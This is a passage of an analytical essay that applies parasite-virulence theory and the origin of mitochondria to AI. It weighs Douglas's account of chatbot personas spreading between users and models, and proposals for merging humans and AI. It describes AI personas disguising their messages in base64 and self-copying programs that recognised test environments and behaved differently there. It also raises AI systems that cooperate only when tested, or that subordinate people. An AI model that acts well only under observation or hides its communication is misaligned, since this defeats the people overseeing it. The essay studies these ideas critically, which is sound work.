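| Faster multiplication and more virulence | 14 | Clear: slope 0.64, standard error 0.17 |
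| Faster multiplication and more transmission | 10 | Clear: slope 0.94, standard error 0.04 |
| More virulence and more transmission | 9 | Unclear: slope −0.02, standard error 0.29 |
| More virulence and slower recovery | 1 | Too few to combine |

The slopes are in standardised units. The first two results support the idea that a parasite's multiplication inside the host harms the host and helps the parasite spread. But the hypothesis is mainly about the link between virulence and transmission. The slope for that link could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.55, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong link in either direction or no link at all. The analysis also did not show that transmission levels off as parasites multiply faster, and the model has a peak only if it does.

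Some single studies support the trade-off more clearly. In *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen*, samples of a bacterium that caused more swelling around the eyes also passed to uninfected animals faster. Comparisons between species can give the opposite result. *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens* (Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues, 2017) compared 61 human pathogens and found that the slower-growing ones were more virulent. This is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks, because the hypothesis concerns competing strains of one parasite, and two species can differ in many other ways.

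Measurement is another difficulty. Models use a death rate, while experiments often record weight loss or the share of hosts that die. Strains that kill similar shares of their hosts can have very different death rates. A strain that kills 95 per cent of rabbits over four weeks has a much lower daily death rate than one that kills 99 per cent in ten days.

### Whether the route of transmission matters

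The best-supported prediction about transmission routes is that passing from parent to offspring favours milder parasites, because the parasite then depends on its host reproducing. Cressler and colleagues cite a comparison of worms that live in fig wasps, in which the worms that spread more between unrelated wasps reduced their hosts' lifetime reproduction more. In several experiments, virulence fell when researchers increased transmission from parent to offspring and rose when they increased transmission between unrelated hosts.

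Ewald also predicted that parasites carried by insects would be more virulent than those that pass directly between hosts, because a mosquito can feed on someone too ill to move. Later models showed that this does not hold in general, and Cressler and colleagues call the evidence equivocal. Mosquitoes carry the myxoma virus, for example, but it still did better in rabbits that lived longer.

The main dispute is about parasites that can survive outside a host. Biologists use the name "curse of the pharaoh" for the idea that a parasite may lose little when its host dies if its spores can survive in the soil for years. The name refers to Lord Carnarvon, who died after entering Tutankhamun's tomb. In 1996 Sebastian Bonhoeffer, Richard Lenski and Dieter Ebert modelled the idea mathematically and found that durable spores do not favour higher virulence once the number of infections is stable.

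This follows from the formula for R0. If the parasite spreads only through spores, and spores that last twice as long have twice the chance of meeting a host, every R0 in the earlier table doubles, to 5.06, 6.32 and 5.06. The peak remains at a virulence of 0.4, because a host produces spores only while it is alive. In their model, durability could favour virulence only while numbers were still changing, as in an epidemic.

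Walther and Ewald objected that this model leaves out movement. People who are very ill stay in bed and meet fewer others, so direct transmission falls once virulence passes a certain point. Spores reduce that loss because healthy people come to them. Durability would then favour virulence because the parasite would depend less on hosts being well enough to go out.

They tested the idea on 16 pathogens that infect the human airways, using published data to estimate deaths per infection and survival outside the body. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Smallpox, which killed about 10 per cent of those infected, and tuberculosis, which killed about 5 per cent without antibiotics, were among the most durable, while the viruses that cause most colds were neither durable nor deadly. The correlation held when the researchers allowed for similarities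 between related species. However, ten of the 16 pathogens tied for the lowest durability, so the result mostly reflects a difference between those ten and the other six.

Bonhoeffer and his colleagues had named measles as an exception because it is virulent but does not last long outside the body. Walther and Ewald replied that measles kills only about 7 in 100,000 of those infected, so it is not very virulent. That figure leaves out deaths from bacterial infections that follow measles. Deaths per case had fallen about twentyfold during the twentieth century, largely because antibiotics and better nutrition reduced the harm from these infections. The reply therefore depends partly on whether deaths from these infections are counted.

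Later theory has narrowed the disagreement. Cressler and colleagues report that durability favours virulence if the parasite also spreads directly, if it spreads only after its host dies, or if one host can carry several strains. The data are still mixed. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* cites a meta-analysis of eight datasets in which durability and virulence seemed to increase together in bacteria and fungi, but in viruses more of one seemed to mean less of the other. A further 22 studies showed no common pattern. *Variation in bacterial pathotype is consistent with the sit-and-wait hypothesis* (Rayner, Lavenir and colleagues, 2024) supports Walther and Ewald's side with evidence from a pig bacterium.

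In *Virulence Evolution*, Silva and Koella (2025) found the opposite in a parasite of mosquitoes. After 90 days of storage at 20°C, spores from their most virulent lines infected 60 per cent of the mosquitoes exposed to them, compared with 78 per cent for spores from lines selected for killing early. But they measured virulence by the peak death rate, and by the average lifespans they report, the early-killing lines were the deadliest.

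### Douglas's account of chatbot personas

Douglas (2026) applies these ideas to chatbots in the blog post *Persona Parasitology*. Three parasitologists read a draft and found its parasitology broadly sensible. Douglas argues that the parasite is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, much as a virus can live in different hosts, and that the persona, which Lopez had treated as the parasite, is a symptom of it.

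The persona's manner is therefore a poor guide to its effects. A persona could sincerely express affection, or distress at the end of a chat, because text that produces such personas gets copied more. The pattern behind it could still do a lot of harm.

Douglas distinguishes four routes and expects each to favour a different level of harm.

| Route | Biological comparison | Expected harm to users |
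|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with one user | Direct contact | Low, because the user has to keep coming back |
| Posts and seeds that the user spreads online | An insect that carries the parasite | Higher, though a visibly unwell user persuades fewer people |
| Text that later models learn from in training | Spores in the soil | Highest, because the user only has to upload the text |
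| Messages from one AI to another | Direct contact between AIs | Unclear, because nothing selects against harm to people |

The row on private relationships counts persistence as spread. A persona that stays with one user for a year is like a long infection, but its R0 is 0 if nobody else picks up its text. Transmission from parent to offspring is a better comparison, because each new chat inherits the pattern from the previous one through a spore or the chatbot's memory. That comparison would support Douglas's conclusion better, since a user who breaks down ends the whole line of chats.

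Even then, "low harm" would have a narrow meaning, because *v* in the formula covers only harm that cuts the infection short. For a persona, that means harm that makes the user stop, for instance by putting them in hospital. If someone happily holds a false belief for years and loses their savings and friends because of it, that harm does not add to *v*. Douglas warns of personas that win as much devotion as possible without quite making the user unable to function. Such a persona could be among the worst by the standard of people's own goals.

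The prediction about training data has a different problem. If a user uploads a manifesto once and then falls ill, the illness doesn't reduce the number of copies, so selection no longer acts against the harm. That doesn't mean selection favours it. In the trade-off model, harm increases because it comes with more transmission. To predict that these personas will get worse, we would need evidence that more harmful texts lead to more posting or are more likely to influence a later model. Douglas suggests this could happen if a user's dramatic breakdown attracts attention, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

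Discussing messages between AIs, Douglas notes that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. The myxoma virus fits this pattern, as it is harmless in one rabbit species and deadly in another. But people rarely hear about infections that jump between species and do no harm, so we can't use famous pandemics to estimate how likely a jump is to turn out badly.

### Four disanalogies

Douglas lists four differences from biology that could make his predictions fail even if the general idea is right. Each affects a different part of the argument.

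Pieces of text can recombine freely. Someone can take the symbols from one persona, the plea for rights from another and a seed from a third. If this happens often, there may be no stable strains to compare. Douglas guesses that such mixing will be uncommon, because a strong sense of identity seems to help personas spread.

Language models can also do something like reasoning. A parasite improves through random changes, most of which fail, while a model could work out which message would persuade a particular reader. One of Douglas's readers thought this undermined many of the predictions, since they assume that improvement comes mainly from selection. Douglas replied that food preparation methods and social norms also improved largely through selection, often without anyone knowing why they worked, and tentatively expected the same for AI.

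Companies replace or update AI models every few months, which may favour patterns that can live in any model or may wipe the patterns out. Under the trade-off model, there is another possibility, which Douglas doesn't mention. If retiring an AI model ends infections for reasons unrelated to the harm they cause, it acts like a higher natural death rate and should favour more virulence among the patterns that survive.

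Human control may have the most influence on whether the harm grows or fades. Developers can retrain a model, forum owners can remove posts, and either can change the conditions faster than a pattern could adapt. A prediction from parasitology can therefore fail because someone intervened.

Another reader raised the more basic objection that training, not Darwinian selection, shapes these systems. This is right about the weights, since their copies are normally exact, but Douglas's replicator is text, which varies when people and models rewrite it. The objection is stronger if most personas arise independently in each chat, as Lopez's evidence suggests, because they would then have no inherited differences for selection to act on.

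### The predictions and what is known so far

Douglas says what would count against the idea, which makes the post unusually easy to test.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Evidence by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strains appear within about a year, each suited to one route or type of user | The personas still look and behave alike in late 2026, or one persona often uses several routes | No published survey sorts personas by route |
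| Traits that help spread, such as asking to continue or seeding new chats, become common, while spirals and symbols drift | The decoration stays and the useful traits fade | Suggestive laboratory results with AI agents, none from users |
| If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones appear within months | Suppression works and nothing replaces them | No published search for disguised personas |
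| Harm splits into very mild and severe cases, with few in between | Most cases stay in the middle | Clinical records cover only severe cases |

Douglas may be right to expect several strains, but that prediction doesn't follow from the simple model, in which one strain wins. *Beyond R0 maximisation* (2018) points out that the rule "the highest R0 wins" excludes diversification and usually fails when a parasite has several transmission routes. Predicting several strains would require a model of how the routes compete, with separate estimates for each route.

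There may also have been too little time for strains to separate. The roughly 18 months from April 2025 to October 2026 would allow about 39 generations if a pattern passed to a new user every two weeks, but three if it had to wait for a new model to learn from its posts and a suitable one appeared every six months. Douglas accepts that strains may take longer to separate if cases remain few, but says that parasitology would then be of little use for predicting what happens.

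In the mind virus experiments with AI agents, an invitation to join could outlast a text's original message, which gives some support to the prediction about useful traits. But researchers had bred those texts to spread, and no human users took part.

Douglas supports the prediction about disguise by citing personas that wrote to each other in base64. Those exchanges date from 2025, before OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o, so they don't show a response to suppression. A successful disguise would also be hard to detect, so researchers who look only for spirals and find fewer can't tell whether the personas have disappeared or changed.

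Douglas is least sure of the prediction about harm. It is also the easiest to confirm by mistake, because quiet users rarely post and dramatic cases reach the news. Reported cases would probably include few in the middle even if the true distribution had never changed.

### What followed the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 was the biggest change to the personas' surroundings since they appeared. The available observations point to a decline. One of Douglas's readers thought the removal had ended new cases on any large scale. A moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI, which used to receive many such posts, had the impression that they had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, but had not counted them and did not say when the fall happened. About half of Lopez's original cases had already gone quiet by December 2025,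 so part of the decline came before the final withdrawal.

If these impressions are right, they fit the view that GPT-4o's training caused most of the cases, but they don't rule out a parasite. Suppose each case had led to 1.5 others, 1.2 of them among people using GPT-4o. Without that model, each case would lead to only 0.3 others, and the pattern would die out, as an infection does when its most susceptible hosts are gone. Both explanations predict fewer cases, so we can't tell them apart from a falling total.

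The two explanations differ on where the remaining cases come from. Most new personas on other models should trace back to earlier seeds, spores or posts and share arbitrary details with them if the pattern spreads through text, but not if the models produce the personas unprompted.

Nobody appears to have published the necessary count. Researchers could make one by randomly sampling posts about chatbots from the same forums for every month since January 2025. They should not search for spirals, because that would miss personas that had changed their style. Readers who did not know a post's date could then record which model the user had, how the persona began, which traits it showed and whether it asked to be copied. Dividing the count by the total number of posts would allow for changes in the forums' popularity. A sudden drop in February 2026 would be much better evidence than a slow decline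 over the whole period.

To look for strains, researchers could group the texts by wording alone and check whether the groups match the routes by which the personas spread. To test the claims about harm, they would need to ask the same questions of users from each route and of similar chatbot users who had no persona. If 10 per cent of private users and 30 per cent of those who posted widely had suffered serious harm, about 60 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. They could also follow individual texts to see whether the more harmful ones were copied more. This would give a first estimate of *b*(*v*), the part of the trade-off model that nobody has measured for personas.

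The trade-off model gives no general reason to expect a harmful technology to become milder over time. It can predict whether harm will grow or fade only if we know how harm affects spread, and for chatbot personas that is still unknown. Douglas's post offers useful hypotheses, but there is not yet enough evidence to say whether they predict better than the simpler explanation that one AI model behaved badly and its maker withdrew it.

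## Comparing humans and AI with cells and mitochondria

A parasite that passes only from parents to offspring does best if its hosts live long enough to reproduce. The ancestors of mitochondria went further and lost the ability to live outside the cell. People who expect humans and AI to merge often use mitochondria as their model. Some hope that an AI bound closely to people would come to share their interests, while others fear that people would become the minor part. Both views depend on how the original merger worked.

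### How a bacterium became part of the cell

Roughly 1.5 to 2 billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium but has different membranes and machinery for reading its genes. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, and all animals, plants and fungi descend from this partnership. Their cells are called eukaryotic, meaning that most of their DNA sits in a nucleus.

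The biologist Lynn Margulis made the modern case for this origin in a 1967 paper and a 1970 book. Others had suggested it decades earlier, but few biologists took them seriously. Mitochondria have their own DNA, build some of their own proteins and multiply by dividing, as bacteria do. Gene comparisons later settled the main point. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) explains in the magazine Max Planck Research that mitochondrial genes match those of living bacteria, while the nucleus has genes that match those of living archaea.

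A free-living bacterium usually has thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have 37. Of these, 13 carry instructions for proteins and the other 24 help build those proteins. A mitochondrion needs more than 1,000 different proteins, so the cell makes nearly all of them from genes in the nucleus and sends them in. Some of the ancestral bacterium's genes disappeared because the cell already did their job, and others moved to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks open, pieces of its DNA sometimes end up in the nucleus and become part of a chromosome. If the new copy of a gene works, the mitochondria can lose the original. Genes have moved mostly in this direction, partly because a cell has many mitochondria and can survive the loss of one, but has only one nucleus.

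Mitochondria and their host cells also came to be inherited together. People get their mitochondria from their mother's egg and almost never from their father. If a woman has no children, neither her mitochondria nor the genes in her cell nuclei reach the next generation, so a mitochondrial mutation that makes women infertile dies out.

Even after more than a billion years of living together, their interests still conflict when they are inherited by different routes. Many plants make both pollen and seeds, but usually pass on their mitochondria only through seeds. Suppose a plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fertilises 100 more on other plants. A mitochondrial mutation then stops it making pollen, and the saved resources let it produce 120 seeds. Its mitochondria are now in 120 seeds instead of 100, but its nuclear genes are passed on to only 120 seeds instead of 200. Biologists have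 found mitochondria that cause this kind of male sterility in many plant species, and have also found nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

Biologists still disagree about much of this history. The archaeon may have swallowed the bacterium, or the bacterium may have invaded it. Some think the bacterium began as a parasite, and others think the archaeon lived on hydrogen that the bacterium gave off. Nobody knows how complex the archaeon already was when the bacterium arrived, so it is unclear how much of the complexity of later cells came from mitochondria. Anyone who claims that people and AI are now at the same stage as the early partners is comparing them with something nobody has reconstructed.

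### How two reproducers become one

This merger is one of a small number of evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of one new reproducing whole. In others, genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals, and solitary insects gave rise to colonies such as beehives. Rainey (2023) distinguishes two types of transition in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. In a fraternal transition the parts are relatives, like the cells of one animal, while in an egalitarian transition they are different kinds of thing, like the archaeon and the bacterium. "Egalitarian" refers to the parts' separate origins and doesn't mean they end up as equals.

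Natural selection can't explain the start of a transition by itself. It can improve groups only if they already differ, reproduce and resemble their parent groups, and these are the properties that need explaining. Rainey and his colleagues think the environment can supply them at first, and call this ecological scaffolding. Rainey imagines a pond where bacteria get enough oxygen only at the surface, and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. On each reed, a single cell founds a mat of descendants. When a mat grows too heavy, it dies, and a cell from another mat may drift over and start a new one on the bare reed. The mats now have parents and offspring, although the cells cannot reproduce as a group. Mats that last longer have more chances to found others, so selection favours cells that make durable mats, even if those cells grow more slowly.

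### The red and green bacteria

Rainey also reports a two-partner experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two types of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. An even mixture looked yellow, which the researchers used as the measure of success. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mixture. They then moved two samples of about 100 cells from each remaining community into fresh wells, so each had two offspring.

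Keeping the communities yellow was difficult because green cells grew faster than red ones, so their share rose in every well. Chance also upset the balance, since a sample of 100 cells from an even mixture can easily contain 45 of one colour and 55 of the other. In a control experiment, the researchers chose the surviving communities at random, and after 35 rounds only green cells remained. When they chose by colour, the communities stayed yellow, because selection among communities outweighed the advantage that green cells had within each one.

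The experiment shows that an outside rule can make two partners evolve as a unit, but not that they would stay together if the rule ended. Rainey expects longer selection to favour mutations that make the cells regulate their own ratio. He cites a mathematical study in which such regulation evolved and then continued without the outside rule, but he doesn't report seeing it in these bacteria. Both types of bacteria could reproduce from the start, but today's AI systems reproduce only when people copy them.

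### A rule about children's devices

Rainey then applies the idea to people and their AI devices. People already meet the conditions for natural selection. Devices don't reproduce, but a law could make up for that by requiring everyone to have an AI device and its contents to be copied to a new device for each child. If a device had learned to respond in ways that helped its owner raise more children, the children's devices would respond in the same ways. Person and device would then evolve as a pair. He sees little difference in principle between this and the early evolution of the eukaryotic cell, and expects that selection would make the partners depend on each other until the law was no longer necessary.

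He sees a beginning of this in parents who hand down old phones with their apps and subscriptions. He thinks the law would probably work best if children received a copy of one parent's device, because if children got mitochondria from both parents, conflicts between the two sets could harm them. He also worries that a government, a religion or a political party could interfere with what parents pass on.

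Rainey himself raises the objection that people have lived with hammers far longer than with AI. Hammers affect survival, and people pass on hammer designs. He replies that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so people and AI could come to depend on each other much faster. That explains why AI might change people more than a hammer does, but it doesn't provide the inheritance, which would have to come from the law in either case.

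Language is a more difficult comparison for Rainey. Children nearly always learn their parents' language, and it is hard to do well in any society without one. Yet Rainey counts language among the things that changed human evolution without making a new kind of individual (*Autogenic transitions in individuality*, 2026). One likely reason is that children also learn language from people other than their parents, so immigrants' children soon speak like their neighbours' children. People pick up AI systems from schools, employers and friends in the same way. A law would have to prevent this for many generations before each family's AI had its own line of descent.

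### Whether dependence is leading to a merger

No country has such a law. Rainey and Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), asked whether growing dependence might lead to a merger anyway, and argued that people and AI could come to function as one individual, with selection acting on the two together. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a press release from Rainey's employer, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs they see. AI systems already influence who finds a partner, a job or a place in education. People train AI, which then changes how they behave. People who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it harder to manage without it.

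In the future they describe, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI coordinated information. Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, told the Santa Fe Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions took away the parts' autonomy but produced more stable forms of life. The institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that both researchers also think it is hard to predict whether the result would be adaptive, and that they want humans to steer the process so that people can still act for themselves.

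Rainey and Hochberg admit that the analogy is imperfect. The archaeon and the bacterium each reproduced before they met, whereas people built AI. In this respect, AI is more like agriculture or language. The AI they imagine is also a single system spread throughout society, which may rewrite its own code but doesn't replicate.

This weakens the comparison considerably. A single system can change over time, as a legal code does, but not by selection, which requires several systems to select among. AI can still affect human evolution. If a dating service consistently matched some people and ignored others for generations, the inherited traits of the population could change. But the service would be part of people's environment, as the climate is, and only the people would be evolving.

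### Three routes to a merger

In his 2026 paper, Rainey starts from the point that AI came from within the human lineage. He calls a transition autogenic if one of the new individual's components arises this way. His clearest biological example of a new lineage arising from within is a cancer that spreads between animals, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. The tumour cells descend from an animal's own tissue but now reproduce and evolve by themselves. But they became parasites and never merged with their hosts. Rainey then sets out three routes for people and AI.

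| Route | What would happen | Would person and AI reproduce as a unit? | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | People keep updating AI systems, which affect who does well but leave no offspring | No | Rainey places current language models here |
| Replicating AI | AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete, and some form partnerships with people | Yes, if the partners' reproduction became linked | Such populations are known only from closed simulations |
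| Inherited AI | Each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used | Yes, for as long as the rule of inheritance held | Some parents pass on phones, accounts and settings |

Rainey calls the first route "persistence without descent". He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Selection would then favour people who fitted that system, though the AI would still have no offspring.

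The second route is closest to the origin of mitochondria, and also the hardest to control. Rainey's essay describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with self-copying programs much like those in Tierra. Ofria wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. Soon, programs evolved that recognised the test environment and paused their copying there. After passing, they returned to the population and took it over. Ofria then varied the test environment at random, and the programs evolved a way around that too. If people tried to create a partnership by keeping only the self-copying AI systems that cooperated in tests, the systems might likewise evolve to cooperate only when tested.

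Companies might provide a quicker path than families. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines, training and methods of making decisions, someone could copy it to a new place and recruit staff around it, creating an offspring company that resembled its parent. Selection would favour the combinations that copied themselves most reliably, and he expects such companies to select, train and keep people who did what the AI required. This is the easiest of his scenarios to imagine, because fast-food chains already do something similar with a manual. But the offspring are companies, and the staff would still have families that the company did not produce, so this gives us no reason to expect the staff to merge with the AI biologically.

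The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that it only clarifies how people could recognise a merger between humans and AI, and does not predict one.

### The dispute over human societies

Some researchers think whole human societies have already gone through a transition of this kind, or have started one. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, outlines two proposals. Carmel suggests that an entire society gradually becomes a crude organism. Andersson and Czárán suggest that a closed group of people and its culture formed a new individual at least half a million years ago, and possibly two million.

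Rainey is unconvinced. One society may expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. A beehive produces daughter hives whose members descend from a single queen, and human societies have no equivalent. To create an equivalent, a government would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to move or have children outside their group, and split any group that reached a set target. He finds it inconceivable that groups would follow these rules without constant enforcement, because individuals would have too much to gain by breaking them.

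Rainey cites a 2023 paper on the question by the biologist Daniel McShea, who gave further reasons for doubt. People belong to many overlapping groups, while a cell belongs to one body. People can also change their roles, whereas a nerve cell can't become a liver cell. When parts combine into a new individual, they usually become simpler, as mitochondria did, but people show little sign of this.

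The first two objections apply to people and AI as well. Someone may use one chatbot at work and another at home, and replace both next year. It is hard to say which pairing of person and chatbot would be the new individual.

### Mergers as a hope for alignment

Alignment is the problem of making AI act as people intend. A mitochondrion that kills its cell dies with it, so someone might hope to solve alignment by making AI equally dependent on people. *The Next Great Symbiosis* (2025), a post on The Node, a site for biologists, draws on the origin of mitochondria for a "roadmap" to a more ethical and more powerful partnership with AI.

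Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, sets out the most ambitious version of the comparison in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* He argues that life becomes more complex largely through symbiogenesis, in which existing forms of life combine into new ones, and he treats people's interdependence with their machines, including AI, as a continuation of this process. His simulation of random strings supports the first part of the argument, because pieces of code combined into programs that could reproduce. But a person and a chatbot are not copied together, as the combined code in the simulation is.

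The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that four people organised in September 2026, partly funded by Google. Its members plan a position paper, and some want to build combined human and machine systems. James Evans, one of the organisers, said that in this view AI "in some sense becomes part of us". The institute explains that the organisers borrowed the idea from biology because AI systems, like living things, use energy, learn and have agency. These similarities don't support the hope for alignment. Wolves and sheep also have all three in common without sharing interests, and none of the three gave mitochondria and cells a common interest.

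The Santa Fe Institute also counts single cells joining to form multicellular life as symbiogenesis. An animal's cells usually descend from a single fertilised egg, so their genetic interests were almost identical before they began to cooperate. People and AI systems don't have that advantage, and this difference is easy to miss when the same term covers mergers between related and unrelated partners.

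A similar problem affects claims that AI is a "major evolutionary transition". ProSocial World's *Evolving AI*, the announcement of a meeting at Harvard in October 2026, uses this phrase for changes that brought either a new system of inheritance or a new level of individuality. AI might well meet the first criterion, as a new way to store and pass on information. Writing would probably meet it too, although people and writing did not combine into a new kind of individual. Only the second criterion, a new level of individuality, bears on whether AI and people would come to have the same interests.

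### What the hope leaves out

The analogy with mitochondria depends on shared reproduction. Mitochondria and the nucleus have largely the same evolutionary interests because they reach the next generation through the same children. AI systems don't reach new users that way. A chatbot's maker finds customers through advertising, employers and app stores, and loses nothing if its current users never have children. This resembles transmission between unrelated hosts, which led to more harm in experiments on parasites.

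Dependence can't substitute for this link. A person with a pacemaker may die without it, but the two don't form a new kind of organism, because the person's children are born without one. Dependence also doesn't guarantee good treatment. An AI system that needed people to run power stations would need some people to do that job, but it wouldn't need everybody to flourish. It could also stop needing them if machines became able to do the work. Butler's prediction that machines would treat people well has the same weakness. A company or an AI system may be able to replace its workers, whereas a mitochondrion can't exchange its cell for another.

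Human generations are also long. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations of 27 years would take 945 years. Suppose that half the population used assistant A and half used assistant B, that every child inherited its parents' assistant, and that users of A had 5 per cent more children. This would be strong selection by human standards, but A's share would still take about 45 generations, or 1,200 years, to rise from 50 to 90 per cent. If companies released two new models a year, they would release about 2,400 in that time. Rainey accepts that devices and operating systems will change quickly, and requires only that what the AI has learned about its users be passed on. But that record would still have to survive thousands of transfers from one model to the next.

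Selection also leaves us with biased examples. We can study mitochondria because that partnership lasted. If a thousand other bacteria entered archaea and killed them, or died inside them, we would probably find no trace. Even old and successful partnerships can end. Weevils had carried one bacterium for tens of millions of years before the ancestors of today's grain weevils replaced it with another. So mitochondria show that a merger can lead to lasting cooperation, but we can't infer from them how often that happens.

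Finally, the success of the whole doesn't show that its parts do well. Eukaryotic cells have been very successful, and mitochondria exist in vast numbers, but a mitochondrion has no life that could go well or badly. Chickens do have such lives, so they are a better guide. There are more than 20 billion of them because people find them useful, and many live in cramped cages. Hochberg is describing the whole when he says that earlier transitions produced more stable forms of organisation, but people deciding whether to merge with AI would want to know how the parts fare.

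Engineers could still try to give an AI system a stake in its users' welfare, such as by keeping it running only if its users were doing well a year later. This proposal doesn't depend on any theory of mitochondria, and engineers should judge it by testing the system itself. The example of plants and their mitochondria suggests looking for ways the AI could gain at the user's expense. It also makes sense to check whether the AI behaves well only while someone is measuring, given what happened with Ofria's programs.

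### Who would be the mitochondrion

Rainey draws a warning from the same biology. In every known transition the parts lost autonomy, and the partners in the eukaryotic cell lost it unequally. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became an energy supplier with only a remnant of its genome. If selection acted on a combined human-AI individual, it would make no difference which partner had created the other, so humans could end up as the essential but subordinate part. In his essay, Rainey adds that people today would probably be horrified by the result, but that those already part of it might have little awareness of having once been independent.

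This argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that inventors stay in charge of their inventions. It does not show that subordination is likely, because it applies only if humans and AI form a composite, and it needs the same shared reproduction as the hopeful version. The history is also less one-sided than the argument suggests. Of the genes in our nucleus with recognisable relatives among bacteria or archaea, more resemble bacterial genes than archaeal ones. Some of these bacterial-like genes came from the ancestor of mitochondria, so that ancestor's genes help to run the nucleus to which mitochondria are subordinate.

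The way mitochondria lost their genes may have a closer counterpart in how people use AI. A working copy of a gene appeared in the nucleus, and the original then became unnecessary. Similarly, people write down how to do things, developers train AI on what they wrote, and people may then stop learning to do those things themselves. Unlike a gene that a mitochondrion has lost, these skills can be recovered, because children can still learn to navigate or do long division if someone teaches them. Researchers can study the loss of skills directly by testing people with and without AI, and can explain it without assuming that humans and AI are merging.

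### Thinking together without reproducing together

When people talk about merging with AI, they often mean that a person's memory, plans and judgement become inseparable from a machine, which has nothing to do with offspring. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats this as a separate question. Shi accepts Rainey and Hochberg's framework but points out that a group can be an evolutionary individual without being a thinking one. The reverse can also happen. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, as the extended-mind thesis holds, he and the notebook form one thinking system but will never have descendants together.

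Shi describes five levels of integration, which don't have to follow one another in order.

| Level | What it involves | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | Someone could drop the AI without changing how they usually think | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI finds or organises information, while the person sets goals and judges the results | Common today |
| Recurrent coupling | Person and AI develop lasting routines in which each regularly affects the other's next step | Emerging |
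| Partial informational integration | A shared record means that what the two do next depends on their history together | Possible with some agents and workflows |
| Constitutive integration | Person and AI jointly keep and revise memories of events, and use them across many areas of life | Not established |

For the highest level, Shi would look for evidence that memories pass in both directions, so that a person's recollection changes the AI's record and that record changes what the person later remembers or concludes. The shared memory would also have to last between sessions and be useful for several kinds of task, and the person would have to be able to correct it. Being indispensable isn't enough, because someone who can't find their way without a navigation system is still using an external aid.

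These criteria reflect a particular theory of thought, built around language and the memory of events, and Shi says that choosing it was a theoretical decision. Someone with a different theory might draw the line elsewhere. But researchers could test for such changes within months, whereas testing Rainey's proposal would take generations. The levels also highlight a risk that arises well before any merger. If an AI system's permanent record of someone's life contains a mistake, the mistake can affect later advice and even how that person describes themselves.

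The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology announced a November 2026 workshop in Plön on these ideas, but no papers or results from it appear to be available yet.

The origin of mitochondria shows that two independent lineages can become one individual. It doesn't support predictions that people and AI will come to share their interests, or that people will end up subordinate, because both predictions depend on a joint line of descent, which people and AI don't have. That would change if children routinely inherited their parents' AI and kept it, or if AI systems began to reproduce by themselves and their reproduction became tied to ours. Until then, "dependence on AI" is a more accurate term than "merger", and it doesn't imply that the dependence is good or bad for us.

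## Choosing remedies by analogy: quarantine, immunity, diversity and safety levels

People who compare a technology with a disease often propose to treat it like one, for example by quarantining AI agents, vaccinating software or keeping powerful models in something like a secure laboratory. Such a remedy can work only if the cause it acts on in biology is also present in the technology. Draining a marsh prevents malaria because the mosquitoes that carry it breed in still water, but it does nothing about influenza, even though both diseases cause fever and spread in epidemics.

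### Immunisation

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless form or fragment of a pathogen, so the body can respond quickly if the real pathogen arrives. It also protects unvaccinated people, because chains of infection tend to end when they reach someone immune.

Suppose a share *p* of the population is immune and people meet at random. A case that would have infected R0 others now infects only R0(1 − *p*). The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, which means that

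*p* > 1 − 1/R0

If R0 is 2, as in the earlier example of agents passing on an instruction, half the population must be immune before the outbreak stops growing. Measles, with an R0 usually put at 12 to 18, requires 92 to 94 per cent. If a vaccine protects only 80 per cent of the people who receive it, the share who need to be vaccinated is the required immune share divided by 0.8. That is 62.5 per cent for an R0 of 2 and more than 100 per cent for measles, so such a vaccine could not stop measles by itself.

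The nearest equivalent to vaccination in computing is a patch, a change to a program that removes a flaw. Microsoft released a patch about a month before the Code Red worm appeared, but hundreds of thousands of machines still had the flaw that the worm exploited. At the measured starting rate of 1.8 new infections an hour, a machine that stayed infected for a day would have infected about 43 others, which gives an R0 of about 43. Owners would have had to patch nearly 98 per cent of the vulnerable machines to prevent an epidemic.

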